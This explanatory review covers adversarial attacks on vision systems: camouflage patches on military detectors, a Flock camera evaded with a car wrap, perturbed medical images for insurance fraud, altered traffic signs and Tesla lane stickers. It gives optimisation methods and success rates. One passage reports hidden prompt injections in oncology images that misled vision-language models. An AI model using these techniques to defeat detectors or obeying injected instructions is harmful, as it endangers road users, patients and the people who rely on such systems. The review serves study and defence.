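The random patch is a useful control because any large square hides part of the scene. On the aircraft images, it accounts for a sizeable part of the damage. On the drone images, precision fell to 0.02, but average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found nearly as many vehicles, but it also produced many false detections. On the other two sets, the large patch also made the detector miss vehicles. Recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01 on the aircraft images, and from an already low 0.12 to 0.03 on the satellite images.

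Then they printed the patches, the largest four feet square, and fixed them to the Jeep's roof or laid them along its route. They recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet up, and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

They checked whether they had made a mistake. Phone photographs taken close to the printed patches set off false detections, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Patches added digitally to the desert footage also worked, so the desert setting was not the cause. That left size as the likely cause. When they shrank a digital patch to 89.5% of its intended size, the effect disappeared.

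This makes the failure in the desert less surprising and less conclusive. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a square 48 metres across. The team printed it at 1.2 metres, about 40 times smaller. They prepared only one patch for changes of scale, from half to double size, and otherwise did not use expectation over transformation, the method the turtle depended on. A better-prepared attacker would do better, but how much better is unclear. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that even vastly greater resources would not produce a patch that works across a wide range of real conditions, but they call this conjecture.

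### RAND's assessment of the military risk

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a broader study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US Department of Defense, appears to use the same desert footage. Its account is slightly more favourable to the attacker. At about 100 feet, the patches made detectors draw incorrect boxes around the Jeep, for instance by marking it as two objects, but this effect stopped above that height. The difference probably comes from different standards of success, since a badly drawn box is an error but does not hide the vehicle.

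In the study's scenario, US forces use cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals to search for a valuable vehicle that the enemy is trying to hide. The study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies.

A digital attack requires access to the network that carries the images, and an attacker with that access can do more damage by other means. A physical attack meant to fool a distant aircraft might require printed or painted patches at least the size of football fields, which are too large for anything that moves. The attacker also can't control the camera's height or angle. Ordinary methods of concealment are often cheaper and work better.

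Video also helps the defender. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate would still let the detector recognise a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The figure follows if the camera records 30 frames a second and the patch fails in one frame in a hundred, but it assumes the failures are scattered through the video. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next, and a real vehicle might vanish for much longer.

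The study also cites the knowledge an attacker needs as an obstacle, but its own experiment partly contradicts this. The researchers trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with 73% accuracy, then attacked it using the fast gradient sign method. With full knowledge of the weights, the attack cut accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the training data nor the design, and who computed the perturbations on a substitute model, still cut it to 18%. Blurring the substitute's training pictures, to imitate an attacker with a different camera, raised that only to 20%. Secrecy therefore preserved about ten percentage points of accuracy. An attacker without inside knowledge does still have to collect and label enough data to build the substitute. The researchers present the experiment as an illustration and recommend that the Department of Defense repeat it on the models it uses.

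One of their proposed defences was to keep spare models, each trained on its own share of the data, to replace a model whose weights had leaked. With the data split three ways, each model was weaker and scored 10–12% under the black-box attack, worse than the single model's 18%.

The team also simulated an attack on radar that produces detailed images of the ground from a moving aircraft, even through cloud and darkness. The attack used corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and show up as bright spots. Reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored its precision to 56%. A human analyst who sees a cluster of bright spots also knows where to look.

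These arguments are about hiding objects, and several of them are weaker when applied to decoys, which the study left out. Decoys are patterns that make a detector report vehicles that aren't there. The digital versions of the desert patches produced many false detections even in images where they failed to suppress the true ones.

### A Toyota wrapped to confuse a Flock camera

In August 2026 a security researcher reported hiding a whole car from a Flock camera's software. Flock sells roadside cameras that read number plates and check them against police databases. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the company says its system can also identify a vehicle by make, model, colour, damage, roof racks and stickers, so hiding the plate does not make a car anonymous.

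Bill Swearingen, who founded the security firm SIXCYBER, attacked an earlier step, in which the software detects a vehicle in the picture. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), a program generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, then adjusts and retests it if the software still recognises the object. Swearingen used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, and said he had run about 31 million tests. He reported that the resulting patterns defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock.

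Swearingen presented a test on a 2009 Toyota Yaris at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas on 7 August. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had wrapped the car in one of the patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. According to Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, the camera recorded the car but the detection software logged nothing. The wrap left the number plate uncovered because obscuring a plate is illegal. Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," but added that the wheels had been a problem.

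The video Donut Media later released showed a more mixed result. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the camera saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75%, so the wrap had to bring it below that level. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows. A car with its side windows covered is hard to drive safely, and the loud pattern makes it very easy for a person to spot.

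The test also lacked the control that the desert team had used. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them with plain vinyl might have lowered the camera's confidence too. Without a second Yaris in an ordinary wrap, it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the computed pattern. The coverage does not report how many times the car drove past the camera, at what distances or in what light, so there is no attack success rate to compare with other work. The test does establish that patterns developed largely on open-source software can contribute to a failure in a commercial camera that Swearingen did not build, at least once and with the windows covered.

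Flock does not appear to have published a response to the test. It could retrain its detector on photographs of the wrap. Swearingen evidently expects this, since, according to Cluley, he keeps his strongest patterns offline so that manufacturers cannot train against them. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that updating a model to resist a particular attack is often trivial once someone has spotted it. The updated model may still be vulnerable to new patterns.

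### Medical images and billing fraud

RAND's objection to digital attacks is that an intruder in the network has better options. This objection is much weaker in medicine, where the person with a motive to attack may be the one who legitimately creates and submits the image file.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues built classifiers to detect eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. White-box attacks using projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of all three to about zero.

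Their main concern was financial fraud. In the United States, many doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and insurers want evidence that the procedure was necessary. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if its own classifier labels the photograph malignant. A dishonest clinic could add a perturbation to every photograph it submits and be paid each time. An auditor who opened the file would see the patient's real mole and not notice the change. Drug trials create a similar incentive for fraud if a regulator relies on software to judge from scans whether patients have improved.

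Some features of medicine also make attacks easier. Clinics take retinal and chest images in standard positions with standard equipment, so a perturbation does not have to keep working after being printed or viewed from a different angle. Specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so a wrong label on one would raise little suspicion.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues extended the argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), noting that American healthcare providers already tailor their paperwork to insurers' software, for example by choosing the billing code that pays most. On this view, submitting a perturbed image would be a small extension of existing habits, and some people who did it might not think of themselves as attackers. One objection is that a clinic could commit fraud more simply by submitting another patient's scan or billing for an operation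 that never took place. Neither paper reported that anyone had used an adversarial image to cheat an insurer.

Hospitals have since begun to try out general-purpose models that accept both pictures and text, and attackers can mislead these without computing gradients. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues placed written instructions in medical images, some too faint or too small for a person to notice. Across 594 attacks, all four models they tested were susceptible: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. All four date from 2024, and their makers have since released much stronger models, so the result does not give a failure rate for what a hospital would use today. These attacks require less skill than earlier ones because the attacker can type an instruction instead of computing a perturbation.

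### The cost of a false alarm and of a miss

The error an attacker wants, and who it harms, depend on the setting. Missing a rifle defeats a gun detector's purpose, but a false alarm can send armed police towards someone who has done nothing wrong. In October 2025, a detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's crisp packet as a gun, and officers handcuffed him with their weapons drawn. That error was accidental, but an attacker could cause the same response deliberately with an object like the turtle. If a school then made its detector less sensitive, it would be easier to bring in a real weapon.

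When a Flock camera misses a car, it usually does little harm, because the police are not looking for most of the cars it logs. False matches do more harm. Cluley mentions innocent drivers who were stopped at gunpoint after the system misread a plate. The wrap on the Yaris causes only misses. Flock could catch more wrapped cars by lowering the confidence at which its cameras save a photograph. This would mainly require more storage, as long as the plate reader that runs after the detector stayed as strict as before.

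In RAND's scenario, people review the detections but not the footage in which the software found nothing. A false alarm therefore takes up some of an analyst's time, but no analyst sees a vehicle that was successfully hidden. This favours the side doing the hiding, unless the other side's decoys become so numerous that analysts stop trusting the system and leave real detections unread as well.

A missed melanoma can kill the patient, so a developer will usually accept extra false alarms to avoid misses. A clinic committing billing fraud exploits this tolerance because it wants false alarms. The insurer pays for them, and a healthy patient may undergo surgery.

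## Altered traffic signs and patches that hide pedestrians

A traffic sign is an easier target than a vehicle seen from the air. It is flat and stationary, and it takes up a fair part of the camera image as a car approaches. Signs also collect graffiti and stickers, so a few more attract little notice. Much of the research on physical attacks against driving systems has used road signs, most often the stop sign.

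### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed black and white stickers that made a classifier label a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Like the turtle's texture, the stickers had to work on average over many views. An attacker in the street faces two further limits: the change has to stay on the sign, and a printer has to be able to produce it. The method builds both into the optimisation, which chooses the perturbation δ to

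minimise λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), y*)].

The last term is the loss for the target label y*, here "Speed Limit 45", averaged over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. The turtle's makers simulated all their views. Eykholt and colleagues used photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, because a simulation can miss effects that a camera records. They also added simulated crops and brightness changes. The function Tᵢ moves the perturbation with the sign, so if the sign is tilted in a picture, the stickers tilt too.

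M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the chosen areas, so the background stays the same and the remaining changes are shaped like stickers. To choose the areas, the researchers first optimised the perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes. They then put graffiti-shaped masks over the areas where those changes appeared and ran the optimisation again.

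NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each colour in the perturbation, the program multiplies together the distances between it and every colour on a list of printable colours, then adds up the products. A colour on the list is at distance zero from itself, so its product is zero and it adds nothing to the score. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the whole change small.

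To test the result, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. They also mounted a phone on a car, filmed while driving towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures that received the target label.

| Classifier trained on | Change to the stop sign | Target label | Fixed positions | Frames from the moving car |
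|---|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster covering the whole sign | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| American signs | Abstract black and white stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs, with American stop signs added | Abstract black and white stickers | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

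Both classifiers labelled the unaltered stop sign correctly in the comparison pictures. The 100% success rate for the abstract stickers comes from 15 photographs, and in some of them the classifier only narrowly favoured the wrong label. At 5 feet and 45° to the side, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "Stop" 31%. The drive-by figures come from two recordings on a straight road.

Eykholt and colleagues ran a white-box attack on research classifiers they had built themselves. They did not test any car's own software, and the car that carried the phone did not respond to the sign. They also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less carefully, the stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, although the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.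 Press coverage has often blurred the distinction between these classifiers and a working self-driving car. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) described the work as stickers that tricked a self-driving car.

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined the perturbation to a thin band around the edge of the sign, which leaves the number or symbol clear and makes drivers less likely to notice the change. They printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the photographs. The attack fooled the classifier it was computed on 78.3% of the time, and three other classifiers 43% to 52% of the time. The success rate fell as the camera moved back, though a sheet of A4 is much smaller than a road sign.

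### Tape on a speed limit sign

Soon after the sticker experiment, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a production car's camera system in real driving, even though the signs were computed without access to the system's software. The paper describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

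The security company McAfee described the better-known case in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in February 2020. Its researchers first reproduced the sticker attacks on their own classifier. When they then tried their stickers on a 35 mph sign in front of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, the dashboard showed a limit of 85 mph. Both cars had Tesla's first generation of driver-assistance hardware, which used a Mobileye camera system based on the EyeQ3 chip.

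The team then removed stickers to see how few it needed. A single piece of black tape about two inches long that changed the shape of the 3 was enough to produce a reading of 85. McAfee noted that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it.

On these cars the misreading could affect the speed, because a feature called Speed Assist passed the detected limit to the cruise control and the driver could adopt it by tapping a lever twice. When a tester did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it got there. MIT Technology Review wrote that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour", which is more than McAfee reported. The car accelerated only if the driver double-tapped the lever, and according to McAfee the attack seemed to work only with the first version of this cruise control.

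McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019. Both companies thanked the researchers, but Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, and Mobileye announced no plans to change its existing system. Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would fool a person too and that it did not regard this as an attack. It also said the camera was not designed for autonomous driving, which would rely on maps and other data as well. When McAfee tried the tape on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, the camera did not misread the sign, but McAfee called this testing very limited.

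Mobileye's first point is partly convincing, because a 3 with an extra stroke looks more like an 8. The tape resembles a badly painted digit more than a pattern that only a neural network would respond to. However, a person would probably doubt a limit of 85 on a road where everyone drives at 35, and the cruise control had no such check. The tape also makes the case weaker evidence that attacks transfer from one model to another. McAfee computed its original stickers on its own classifier, and they worked almost at once on the Teslas, but a plain strip of tape had the same effect, so the computed pattern may have contributed little. McAfee had checked that randomly placed stickers did not fool its own classifier, but its account does not describe the same check on the cars.

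### Finding a sign in a whole scene

To make a classifier misread a cropped stop sign, an attacker only has to raise the score of one wrong class above that of the correct class. A detector receives the whole scene and proposes many candidate boxes, then discards those with low confidence and removes duplicates of the same object. To hide a sign from it, an attacker has to push every box that covers the sign below the confidence threshold, because the detector still reports the sign if even one box remains.

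The sign's changing size also makes the attack harder. In hand-cropped pictures, the sign always fills the frame and sits in the same place. For a detector on a moving car, the same sign may be a dozen pixels wide at first and hundreds wide a few seconds later, and a pattern that works at one size may blur away or break up at another. The car's camera also records dozens of frames during the approach, so the detector has many chances to identify the sign.

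Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, but they can still be fooled. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites several early studies in which altered signs fooled classifiers but not the detectors of the time. It also describes successful attacks designed for detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues adapted their method to attack a detector called YOLO.

The *REAP* benchmark measures how much harder this is by digitally adding patches to real street photographs of signs. To check that these patches looked realistic, its developers photographed real signs with and without a printed patch, making 44 pairs, and compared the real patches with the simulated ones. The attack was white-box and used one patch for each type of sign. The table shows how often three detectors failed to report a sign correctly.

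| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

Even the smallest patch is easy to see, and it raised the failure rate by only 11 to 18 percentage points. The largest is about the size of the changes Eykholt and colleagues made to their stop sign, which helps explain their high success rates.

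Lighting accounted for much of the gap between this result and earlier ones. A patch on a sign in shadow loses contrast, but many simulations had left it at full brightness. In a version of the benchmark that groups signs by shape, the small patch defeated Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of signs when the researchers pasted it onto a clean drawing of a sign, but on 39.2% of the photographed signs. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

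Training the detectors on patched signs also helped. Faster R-CNN then failed on 3.8% of signs with the small patch, compared with 3.1% without a patch. YOLOF still failed on 57.7% of signs with the largest patch. The attacker in these tests computed each patch from only five photographs of the relevant type of sign, and might do better with more.

### Thirty attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belongs to which car, but the four come from a list of five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

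Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had already hidden signs from detectors other than the one they were computed on: the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method, one by Zhao and colleagues from 2019, and one by Jia and colleagues from 2022. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with those teams' advice. They computed each attack on two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed it as stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source detector.

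The researchers tested the cars at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They started each run about 50 metres from the sign and repeated every combination three times. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign at the point where a driver would need it. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the same attacks to unfamiliar research models. Both successes were against one car's stop sign recognition, one with Eykholt and colleagues' method and the other with Zhao and colleagues'. Neither attack hid the speed limit sign from that car. Jia and colleagues had reported success against a commercial vehicle, but their attack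 failed on all four commercial vehicles tested here.

One car did much worse than the average. It missed the stop sign in every run of two attacks published years earlier, and Wang and colleagues note that it did worse than the research models. They reported the flaw to the manufacturer. They do not know why the car was more vulnerable, but suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may still be using an old model.

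Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The researchers reply that each run gives the car many separate chances to detect the sign, which makes an unlucky streak less likely. More runs would have taken so long that the lighting would have changed. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this assumes that every car the five brands sold had the same software as the model tested.

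### How a car's memory of signs changes the odds

While looking for the cause of the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars stored signs in memory after detecting them. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Even after 60 seconds, those three cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, usually keeps an object for three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

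This makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work throughout the approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store it. A fake sign only has to fool the car once. Suppose an approach gives the car m separate chances to store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ,

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

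With x at 50% and five chances, the attacker hides a sign 3% of the time and makes a false one appear 97% of the time. Averaging over frames would give both attacks the same score of 50%.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs and research detectors. They measured the success rate in each five-metre stretch of the last 30 metres, then calculated the chance that the sign would stay hidden all the way at speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

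| Attack | Own detector, average over frames | Own detector, whole approach | Six other detectors, average over frames | Six other detectors, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail over a whole approach because it works poorly at one range of distances. On the detector it was designed against, Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Zhao and colleagues also designed a poster that makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. By the same calculation, the poster would succeed in 87.6% of approaches on the detector it was designed against and 64.2% on the others, far more often than their hiding attack.

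The formula treats each stretch as independent of the last, much as RAND's calculation did with video frames, so the true chance of hiding a sign is probably higher than these figures. Memory alone also doesn't explain the results on the production cars. All six attacks on stop sign recognition failed against the one car without memory, while the car on which two of them worked does remember signs. Differences between the cars' detectors must matter at least as much.

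The test on the car park roof covered only hidden signs, although the calculation suggests that false signs are more dangerous. It also left out misread signs like the one in McAfee's test. The effect of a misread sign would depend on how the car handles conflicting readings. If the car keeps the first reading it stored, the attack has to work from far away, but if later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work close up.

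### Patches that hide pedestrians and vehicles

Researchers have used the same methods to make detectors miss people, usually with a printed patch worn on the chest. The standard measure, mean average precision, can make these attacks look more dangerous than they are. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which a patch reduces the score almost to zero although the detector still draws boxes on every person. Some boxes cover only the head and shoulders, and others split one person into several pieces. These boxes count as errors, even though a car would still brake for a pedestrian it had only partly detected.

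Cao and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if no box touches the person at all. They designed a patch to meet this stricter test by lowering the detector's confidence and pushing the remaining boxes away from the person. They computed the patch on one detector, YOLOv2, using low-resolution photographs, and tried it on others across eight collections of images, seven of them from driving. The table gives the share of pictures in which at least one person had no box. T-SEA is the earlier patch whose method they built on. On every detector in the table except YOLOv2, at least one other earlier patch had a higher share than T-SEA.

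| Detector | Patch of random noise | T-SEA | Cao and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used to compute the patches) | 16.4% | 67.2% | 71.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 17.0% | 36.2% | 50.2% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2% | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| SSD | 18.2% | 35.2% | 49.5% |

The random patch is a control, as it was in the desert study. On YOLOv4, the computed pattern added only 13 percentage points to the effect of random noise. The standard measure, mean average precision, can be misleading. On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA lowered it from 82.5% with random noise to 53.4%, but the share of pictures with a completely missed person rose by only three percentage points. The new measure is also biased, because one missed person in a crowd makes the whole picture count as a success for the attack.

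In a small physical test, one person stood still with the patch, printed on an A4 sheet, on their chest while a car approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. A phone inside the car filmed the approach. The detector YOLOv4-tiny failed to detect the person for 2.3 continuous seconds, over roughly the last four metres. Three older patches, including T-SEA, hid the person for between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds under the same conditions.

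At that speed the whole approach takes about ten seconds. The longest gap was 2.3 seconds, so the detector must have reported the person at some point before it, and a car that tracks objects between frames might have kept track of the person for most of the gap. At town speeds a car covers about 30 metres in 2.3 seconds, but it would also have to lose the person from much farther away, where a sheet of paper is only a few pixels wide, and nobody tested that.

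In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed one patch on two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to improve transfer. They adjusted the weight of each detector during optimisation so that neither dominated. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the patch lowered the mean average precision of SSD, the only detector it had not been computed on, to 32.1%, compared with 40.1% for a T-SEA patch and 52.1% for a plain white one. The patch did transfer, but only one unseen detector was tested, a 2016 design, and the result relies on the measure that Cao and colleagues criticise. The comparison also favours the new patch, because the T-SEA patch had been computed on only one detector.

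Zhu and colleagues also put printed patches on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors. In a driving simulator, they put patches on the sides and backs of trucks. They describe the success rate in the physical tests as high but publish only example pictures, with no count of frames or attempts, so their results cannot show how often or for how long a patch would hide a real vehicle.

An ordinary patch affects every car that passes, so someone is likely to notice the effect and remove it. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that stays harmless until the attacker shines a laser into the camera of a chosen vehicle. The paper reports an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres, compared with 59% at 7 metres for an earlier patch triggered by sound. The average combines hiding objects with other goals, such as creating false ones and changing labels, so it does not measure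 how often pedestrians are missed. The attacker has to keep the laser on the camera of a moving car and know which camera the car has. The strongest version of the attack also requires knowing which detector the car runs.

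## Road stickers that made a Tesla follow a false lane

A misread lane line can change where a car steers. The best-known test of this is in Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), in which a few small stickers on the road led a Tesla towards oncoming traffic. The lab is the security research team of Tencent, a Chinese internet company that owned shares in Tesla, according to Deng's *Tencent-backed hackers who drew praise from Elon Musk once revealed flaws*. Its researchers used a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1.

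### From the camera image to the steering wheel

The researchers had already found a way to break into the car's Autopilot computer, so they could take its software apart and watch it run. They warn that their reconstruction may not match Tesla's own design. As they describe it, the software worked in five steps:

1. It compressed the brightness range of the raw camera picture, which measured 1280 by 960 pixels, to suit the neural network.
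2. One large network processed the picture for several tasks at once. For lane detection it produced a grid of 640 by 416 values, each giving its confidence that a lane line passed through that point.
3. Ordinary code smoothed the grid, traced lines through the high values, discarded lines that looked like false detections and sorted the rest by type.
4. Using the camera's calibration, the software converted positions in the picture into distances on the road. It added the lines to a map of the car's surroundings, which it updated continuously.
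5. The controller located the car on this map and worked out how to steer. Most of this code consisted of programmed rules and had nothing to do with image recognition.

The controller did not receive camera images directly, so the researchers did not need to understand its rules. They could change the car's path if they could get a false line onto the map.

Breaking into the computer also let the researchers test attacks digitally, by replacing the camera image in memory with an edited one and reading out the resulting lane values. Because Tesla had converted the network to 8-bit arithmetic and compiled some of its layers in a private format, they could not compute gradients and had to use black-box attacks.

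### Erasing a real line and creating a false one

The researchers first tried to make a real lane line disappear. In digital tests, adding strong noise over the left-hand line removed it from the output, but weaker noise made almost no difference. They then put patches around a real line on the road, and the line vanished from the car's display while the one on the right remained. The patches were the smallest physical changes they had made, but they thought a driver would still notice them. They concluded that lane detection was robust against attempts to hide a line, at least without strong light, rain, snow or dust.

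The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many pictures of broken and partly covered lines. Paint on real roads is often worn, so a lane detector that needed a complete line would fail constantly. But a network that has learned to fill in gaps in a faint line might also detect a line where there are only a few marks.

When the researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, the network falsely detected a lane line with high confidence. They then stuck a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection and drove across it using Autosteer, the lane-centring part of Autopilot. The software treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right and steered left. On the far side of the intersection, it mistook the line dividing the two directions of traffic for the right edge of the car's lane, and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

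No later step corrected the error. The researchers concluded that the car steered using only the lane lines its camera detected, and that it should have rejected a lane leading to the wrong side of the road. Their report covers a single scene and gives no speed, number of runs or success rate, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

The training-data explanation is also only a suspicion, since the researchers never saw the data. A simpler explanation is that Tesla set a low threshold for reporting a line. Either would produce a detector that rarely misses a real line but sometimes reports a false one.

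### Turning on the wipers

The same report describes an attack on the automatic windscreen wipers. Most cars detect rain with a small optical sensor, but this Tesla used its wide-angle camera and a separate neural network. The network gave each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen was to be wet. The researchers wanted to raise the score on a dry windscreen.

The researchers tried to estimate gradients from the network's outputs, as labsix had done with Google's service. But they had to upload every trial picture to the car and wait at least a second for each result. At that rate, even labsix's fastest kind of attack would typically have taken more than three hours.

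They turned instead to particle swarm optimisation, a search method that needs no gradients. It keeps a group of candidate solutions, called particles, and moves them all after each round of tests:

v ← wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v.

Here x is a particle's current position, which in this attack is a pattern of noise to add to the picture, and v is the direction and distance it moves. p is the best position this particle has found so far, and g is the best any particle has found. The constants w, c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each term, while r₁ and r₂ are random numbers that keep the particles from all taking the same route. Each particle keeps some of its previous motion and is pulled towards both its own best position and the group's.

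With 50 particles, the search raised the rain score of one picture from 0.0113 to 0.8204. The researchers could hardly tell the altered picture from the original. When they fed the altered one to the Autopilot computer, the wipers started and ran very fast.

The noise in this digital attack covered the whole picture, so nobody could reproduce it in front of a real camera. For a physical version, the researchers put a television in front of the car and used the car's rain score to improve the pattern on the screen. Random black and white dots barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. A computer-generated texture called Worley noise, which can look like stone, cells or water, set off the wipers just as water sprinkled on the glass would. This result is weaker evidence of a hidden flaw than the digital attack, since a texture that resembles water is close to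 what the network is supposed to detect.

### Searching for markings that a driver would miss

The 2019 report gives little detail about how the researchers chose the stickers. In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues treated that choice as a search problem. Several of them worked at Keen Security Lab, and the team used the same car model and 2018 software as the earlier report. They assumed an attacker who owns a Tesla, studies its lane detection and uses the results against other cars of that model.

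Jing and colleagues described each set of markings x by eight numbers, which covered its size, position, brightness, angle and number of pieces. They used real-world units, and a geometric model of the camera worked out which pixels the markings would brighten. An attacker could therefore reproduce a good digital result on the ground, which is difficult with ordinary pixel noise. The search looked for the markings with the highest score

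S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_perturb(x).

V_lane is the sum of the network's confidence over every pixel of the false line it detects. V_perturb is the sum of the brightness the markings add to each pixel they cover in the camera image. A high score means faint markings produce a strong false line, and the score is zero if the network detects no line. The team set the angle and number of pieces by hand and used the search to find the other values.

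They compared five search methods that need no gradients, giving each 30 candidates and 30 rounds:

- Particle swarm optimisation found the highest scores, both for its best result and for the average of its top ten.
- Beetle antennae search tests two opposite points around each candidate and moves towards the better one. The candidates do not share what they find.
- Beetle swarm optimisation combines these two methods. It also did well.
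- Artificial bee colony sends more candidates to search near good positions. It settled fastest, but on much lower scores.
- Simulated annealing tries random nearby changes and sometimes accepts a worse one, so as not to get stuck early.

The methods that did best moved towards higher scores and also shared information between candidates.

An attacker could also start with a large marking and shrink it until the false line disappears. Jing and colleagues tested this method, adjusting one measurement at a time, and it took 1,262 evaluations to reach a score of 369. Particle swarm optimisation reached 450 in 87 evaluations. Part of the difference in evaluations comes from the shrinking method's one-centimetre steps, which could have been larger. The difference in score is more informative, because the best size for a marking depends on its position, and a search that fixes one before the other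 can miss the best combination.

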